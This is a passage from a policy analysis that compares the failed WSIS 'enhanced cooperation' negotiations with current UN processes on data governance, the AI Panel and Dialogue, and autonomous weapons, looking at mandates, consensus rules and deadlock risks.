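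These are smaller requests than the one Singh had defended in 2018. A standing item needs no new organisation, and it resembles the CSTD monitoring that the United Kingdom and Canada had accepted. But the Forum did not specify what the discussions should lead to. Governments could discuss AI every year under such an item without having to decide anything, much as they can at the IGF.

The Forum also defended the phrase "in their respective roles and responsibilities", which Russia had pressed for in 2018. Some governments use it to limit everyone else's role, but the Forum was concerned about companies. It complained that the private sector had made up 40% of attendance at the UN's fourth Financing for Development conference, while civil society organisations reportedly had trouble getting in. It wanted governments to define roles separately for each issue so that businesses could not take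 over the agenda. Other delegations could not easily have known which purpose the phrase was meant to serve.

Drake, speaking in July, had warned against giving enhanced cooperation a central place. He thought that in a more polarised world, with the UN short of money, this could lead to "even greater division and deadlock" than before. Some governments might use it to justify disowning the WSIS process. The danger was greatest from anything that looked like a mandate to debate a new organisation or a binding agreement.

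Drake and the Forum disagree more about the label than the substance. An agenda item at the CSTD is the kind of specific request that Drake recommends, and he said that clearer aims would help any further work there. He would presumably not title the item "enhanced cooperation". The Forum needs the phrase because it wants governments to acknowledge that they made a promise in Tunis and have not kept it. Dropping the phrase would avoid an argument but give up that claim.

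By the final weeks of the negotiations, the Global Digital Justice Forum was no longer pressing the point. Its short joint statement with IT for Change on the second revision of the text did not mention enhanced cooperation. The two organizations asked instead for wording from another part of the Tunis Agenda saying that internet management should be "multilateral, transparent, and democratic", and for a paragraph making digital sovereignty and the right to development central to AI governance.

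Esterhuysen set out a middle position at the July panel. She regards the Tunis wording as "pretty clear" and would keep it, including its exclusion of day-to-day technical matters. She would have the General Assembly, UN agencies and regional bodies report on how they help governments take part on a more equal footing, rather than create a separate body. Their reports would go into the CSTD's review, where governments could comment on whether the efforts were sufficient.

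The proposal would fill a gap in paragraph 71 of the Tunis Agenda, which called for annual performance reports without saying who should receive them or how to measure performance. Esterhuysen names the recipient and lets governments judge the results. But nobody had a standard for checking the reports that UN officials collected in 2009, which suggests a weakness in the proposal. Comments from governments would help only if poorer governments had the staff to read and challenge the reports, and their lack of staff is one of the problems Esterhuysen wants to solve.

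Esterhuysen also objected to definitions that leave out inequality between states, saying that ignoring the imbalance of power behind the demand for enhanced cooperation was "either naive or Machiavellian". Kleinwächter had suggested one such definition at the panel, in which enhanced cooperation means better communication, collaboration and coordination between state and non-state actors. This definition is appealing because it offends nobody, but it is so broad that it could describe almost any meeting.

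### Few writers apply the precedent to AI

Esterhuysen named AI as a new concern but did not predict that talks on AI would fail in the same way. The Forum cited generative AI as a reason for a standing agenda item. The Bot Populi essay comes closest to using the working groups as a warning about AI, but it uses them as background to a complaint about how the GDC organises participation.

Kleinwächter has used the same history differently. Writing after the WSIS review ended in December 2025, he argued that the Tunis Agenda's definition of internet governance is also relevant to AI and that there is "no need to reinvent the wheel". He was recommending a definition that governments had managed to agree on, and his article mentions the working groups only as the source of "two controversial reports".

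IT for Change itself has used the precedent less since 2024. In Bot Populi's *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, it criticised governments for not creating a "dedicated inter-governmental dialogue" on the companies and supply chains behind data and AI. This is much the same demand as before, but it doesn't use the words "enhanced cooperation" or mention the working groups. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026), an essay written before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, draws its lessons from the AI summits held between 2023 and 2026. It mainly criticises the voluntary safety commitments that companies made there.

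The summits are more recent and better known, and they dealt with AI directly, which probably explains the choice. The choice also means that the case for treating enhanced cooperation as a warning about AI comes mostly from one group of connected organisations and a few veterans of the internet debate. Several of them took part in the events they interpret.

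## Whether the UN's AI and data processes are following the same course

Governments can deadlock in at least three ways. They may fail to agree on creating a body, create one but disagree about its purpose, or agree on its purpose but not on the rules it was supposed to produce. They deadlocked over enhanced cooperation in the first two ways, and never got as far as rules for the internet itself.

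Governments have already created the data and AI bodies they promised in the Global Digital Compact (GDC). They still disagree about what some of these bodies are for, and they have hardly begun to negotiate rules.

### The working group on data governance

The closest comparison is the data governance group that the CSTD set up in 2025. Its mandate is paragraph 48 of the GDC, which ITU's *Interoperable data governance* reproduces. Governments asked for a "multi-stakeholder dialogue on data governance at all levels as relevant for development". They encouraged the group to report on its progress by the General Assembly's 81st session, which runs from September 2026 to September 2027. The report should cover recommendations, which "may include" principles of data governance, ways to make data systems work together, sharing the benefits of data, and options for moving data safely across borders.

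This mandate is less demanding than the one the General Assembly gave the first working group on enhanced cooperation, which had to recommend how to "fully implement" a promise. The data group can meet its deadline with a progress report, even if its members agree on very little.

The UN working group on data governance has 27 governments and 27 other members: eight each from business and civil society, seven academics and four people from the technical community. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the governments include the United States, China, India and Cuba. Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran are not members, although they may observe. All three objected to some version of the compromise on the last night of the 2018 talks on enhanced cooperation, so the data group has fewer members likely to block a text for the same reasons. But some people have taken part in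 both processes. Peter Major, who chaired the first group on enhanced cooperation, became the data group's first chair, and Anita Gurumurthy, the executive director of IT for Change, is a member, according to that organisation's *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*.

The members disagreed about the group's purpose at their first meeting, in May 2025. According to CSTD's *Chair’s Summary* (2025), the United States held that countries should govern data nationally. It wanted the group to share information and help countries build capacity, and opposed "formulating universal principles or frameworks". It also rejected references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil and others wanted to keep the GDC's language on the goals and on equity. Gurumurthy and the Gambia asked for explicit remedies for unequal power over data.

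They also argued about how to report disagreement. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted the group to be able to record divergent views, but the United States insisted that even a summary of dissent needed consensus. Under that rule, any member could have blocked both a recommendation and the description of its own objection. In 2018 members had spent much of the last evening arguing over such a description.

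The group settled both points in July 2025, at least formally. In CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025), members defined their mandate only by referring to paragraph 48, so they did not have to choose which of its phrases to repeat. They agreed to work by consensus. If they cannot reach it on a specific issue, the chair will describe the disagreement in a "Chair's note" without presenting either side as the majority. Members may comment on the note but do not have to approve it.

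The note is the most important procedural difference from the earlier groups. It resembles the unranked list of options that Major recommended at the UN panel the same month. But it might not have saved the 2018 talks, because it covers disagreement about specific issues, and Parminder Jeet Singh objected to the list as a whole. If a member of the data group objected to its whole report, the chair could record the objection, but the group would still have no agreed recommendations.

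Pointing to paragraph 48 also left the disagreement about purpose unresolved, because members who want principles and members who think they are optional can both cite that paragraph.

### Slow progress, and some practical obstacles

The group divided its work into four tracks that follow the list in paragraph 48. A government member and a non-government member co-lead each track, and the secretariat has summarised written contributions for them. The tracks give members topics to discuss other than institutions, whereas the groups on enhanced cooperation rarely discussed anything but institutions.

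They have also exposed problems that political agreement alone would not solve. In a submission for a CSTD meeting in November 2026, ODET (2026), the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies, explained that the benefits of data are hard to share fairly because much of the value appears only when someone combines many datasets or uses them in an AI system. By then, it is difficult to tell what each contributor added. ODET described a South African speech dataset that avoids this problem. African researchers use it for free, while other users pay a fee that funds new local data, so nobody has to trace the value afterwards.

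ODET had learned of such cases partly through a workshop it held in February 2026 because governments in the data group had asked for practical evidence. It took the request as a sign that the group's discussion of principles had advanced further than anyone's knowledge of how to apply them. This problem is common in rule-making, and it is healthier than a dispute over a table of contents.

The timetable has slipped by about a year. The group was originally due to hold its sixth and last meeting in April 2026, just before the CSTD's annual session. UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* instead gives dates in June, when members were to discuss a first draft of the report. UNCTAD scheduled further meetings for September and November. Major died in the meantime, and Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, a Brazilian ambassador, replaced him.

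Zhang (2026), who chaired the CSTD's 2026 session, said in July that the Commission would consider the report at its next session, on 19–23 April 2027, and then send it to the General Assembly. That is later than the group planned but still within the GDC's deadline.

The group therefore had no final report in early December 2026, and nobody can yet say whether it will agree on recommendations. A brief by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes the use of data for development, suggests that the content was still open after the first draft. The network proposes that the recommendations cover records of where AI training data came from, and that the group consider pay and conditions for data labelers.

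### The AI Panel and the AI Dialogue

Governments established the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue on 26 August 2025, eleven months after promising them in the GDC. They did so in resolution 79/325, which they adopted without a vote. The Panel consists of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting on AI governance for governments and other stakeholders. Neither body covers military uses of AI.

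The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. That objection would have been enough to stop the appointments under the rule that the enhanced cooperation groups used.

The Panel has since published a preliminary report, which ODET cites. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Its formal outcome is a summary by the co-chairs, so governments did not have to negotiate a common text. Deadlock is almost impossible at such a meeting, so the fact that it took place is weak evidence that governments agree.

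A better test comes in 2027, when the Dialogue moves to New York. Resolution 79/325 asks the co-chairs of that meeting to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which would feed into a review of the GDC. Governments will then have to agree on wording, but the resolution leaves open how specific it should be. It does resemble the Tunis Agenda in that respect.

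### The WSIS review

The twenty-year review of WSIS ended on 17 December 2025 with resolution 80/173, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. The resolution's clearest institutional decision was to make the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) permanent, and it did much less for enhanced cooperation.

Governments have since asked for little action on enhanced cooperation. In the resolution printed in CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026), members repeated the GDC's sentence on the subject and recalled the second working group and its task. They did not mention that the group had failed or ask anyone to resume its work.

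The eight items on the CSTD's provisional agenda for April 2027 include the data group's report but nothing on enhanced cooperation, which the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted as a standing item. By contrast, the General Assembly required UN agencies to draw up plans with measurable targets for other parts of the WSIS programme and to report on them in 2027. The phrase "enhanced cooperation" has thus survived because both sides can tolerate wording that requires nothing of them.

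In April 2025 the United States forced a vote on the CSTD's annual WSIS resolution and lost 33 to 1. The Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future* argues that the vote did lasting damage, because the CSTD had adopted such resolutions by consensus for two decades.

So far the damage looks limited. The Economic and Social Council, the CSTD's parent body, later adopted the same text by consensus, according to CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation*. In April 2026 the CSTD adopted the next resolution, although Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from a paragraph on the gender digital divide. The CSTD's report mentions no vote. However, the resolution mostly reviews other people's work and requires little of governments that dislike it, so a vote on binding rules for AI companies would be a much harder test.

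### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons come closer to negotiating substance. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva decided that experts should start drafting rules and finish within two years. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. These talks work by consensus too, so either country could still block the result. The decision shows that long talks can move forward by consensus, although governments reached it by postponing the question of legal force.

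### Where the comparison holds

The new mandates are much clearer about who should meet and when than about what the meetings should produce. The Tunis Agenda was similarly vague about results. Governments have not settled whether the data group should produce principles, or what a "common understanding" on AI would commit them to.

| | Enhanced cooperation | Data governance group | AI Panel and AI Dialogue |
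|---|---|---|---|
| **Body** | None named | Working group under the CSTD | Expert panel and annual meeting |
| **Deadline** | Start by March 2006, no end date | The General Assembly's 81st session | A report and a meeting every year |
| **If members disagree** | The working groups could not agree how to report it | The chair describes it in a note | The co-chairs summarise the discussion |
| **Expected result** | Disputed | Progress report, perhaps with recommendations | Scientific assessments and discussion |

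US resistance to UN authority is another similarity. But the 2005 dispute was about one power, control of the root zone file, which the US government eventually gave up in the IANA transition. It has no single power over AI to hand over. The companies, chips and data centres belong to many owners, and a government that wanted more influence over them would need rules covering all of them. A similar settlement is therefore unlikely.

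Inequality between countries has also carried over, and is probably worse. ODET puts Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity at well under 1%. The data group's members take part "on equal footing" and can join its meetings online, but limited funding constrained in-person meetings, according to the CSTD's summary of the first meeting. The group has scheduled at least eight meetings, which is a lot for a small delegation, and countries with equal status may still lack the staff to follow four tracks.

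### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is that the UN has already set up these bodies. Supporters of enhanced cooperation spent more than a decade asking for a mechanism, whereas the AI Panel had members within 18 months of the GDC. The internet dispute also had no body like the Panel, which is to report every year. The Working Group on Internet Governance disbanded after producing one report. Scientists cannot settle who should have authority over AI, but they can narrow arguments about its risks, and governments that distrust each other can use the same assessment.

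AI is also changing faster, so a failure would do more harm. After the talks collapsed in 2018, the internet kept working, and anyone who wanted a new body could try again later. According to the brief by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, data can be difficult or impossible to remove once a company has trained a model on it. Rules on consent or payment that arrive three years late may therefore not help people whose data companies have already used.

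### The case for a forum that only discusses

The best argument for the AI Dialogue is the record of the IGF, which people also dismissed as talk. Governments could create the IGF in Tunis because it had no power to decide, and the CSTD now counts more than 180 national, regional and youth forums modelled on it. The talks on enhanced cooperation have produced nothing comparable. Governments will attend a forum in which nobody can lose, even if they would stay away from a negotiation.

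A forum can also be useful before a negotiation, because participants can learn what others mean by a term or find that they disagree less than they thought. In 2018, participants discovered on the last afternoon that they had different understandings of what they had already agreed.

The IGF's history supports only part of this defence. The forum has lasted, but it did not resolve the disagreement over enhanced cooperation in 20 years. The CSTD's resolution calls for "more substantive outcomes" from the forum, so the commission's members evidently think discussion has achieved too little. Delay also benefits the companies that are already ahead. The Dialogue is therefore worth having if it leads to a negotiation somewhere, but it is much less useful if governments treat attendance as a substitute for negotiating.

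On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His call includes an end date, which the Tunis Agenda lacked. It also raises the questions on which enhanced cooperation failed, because governments would have to decide who provides the oversight and whether they answer to the UN. Guterres can't bind governments to his deadline, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will leave the task to his successor.
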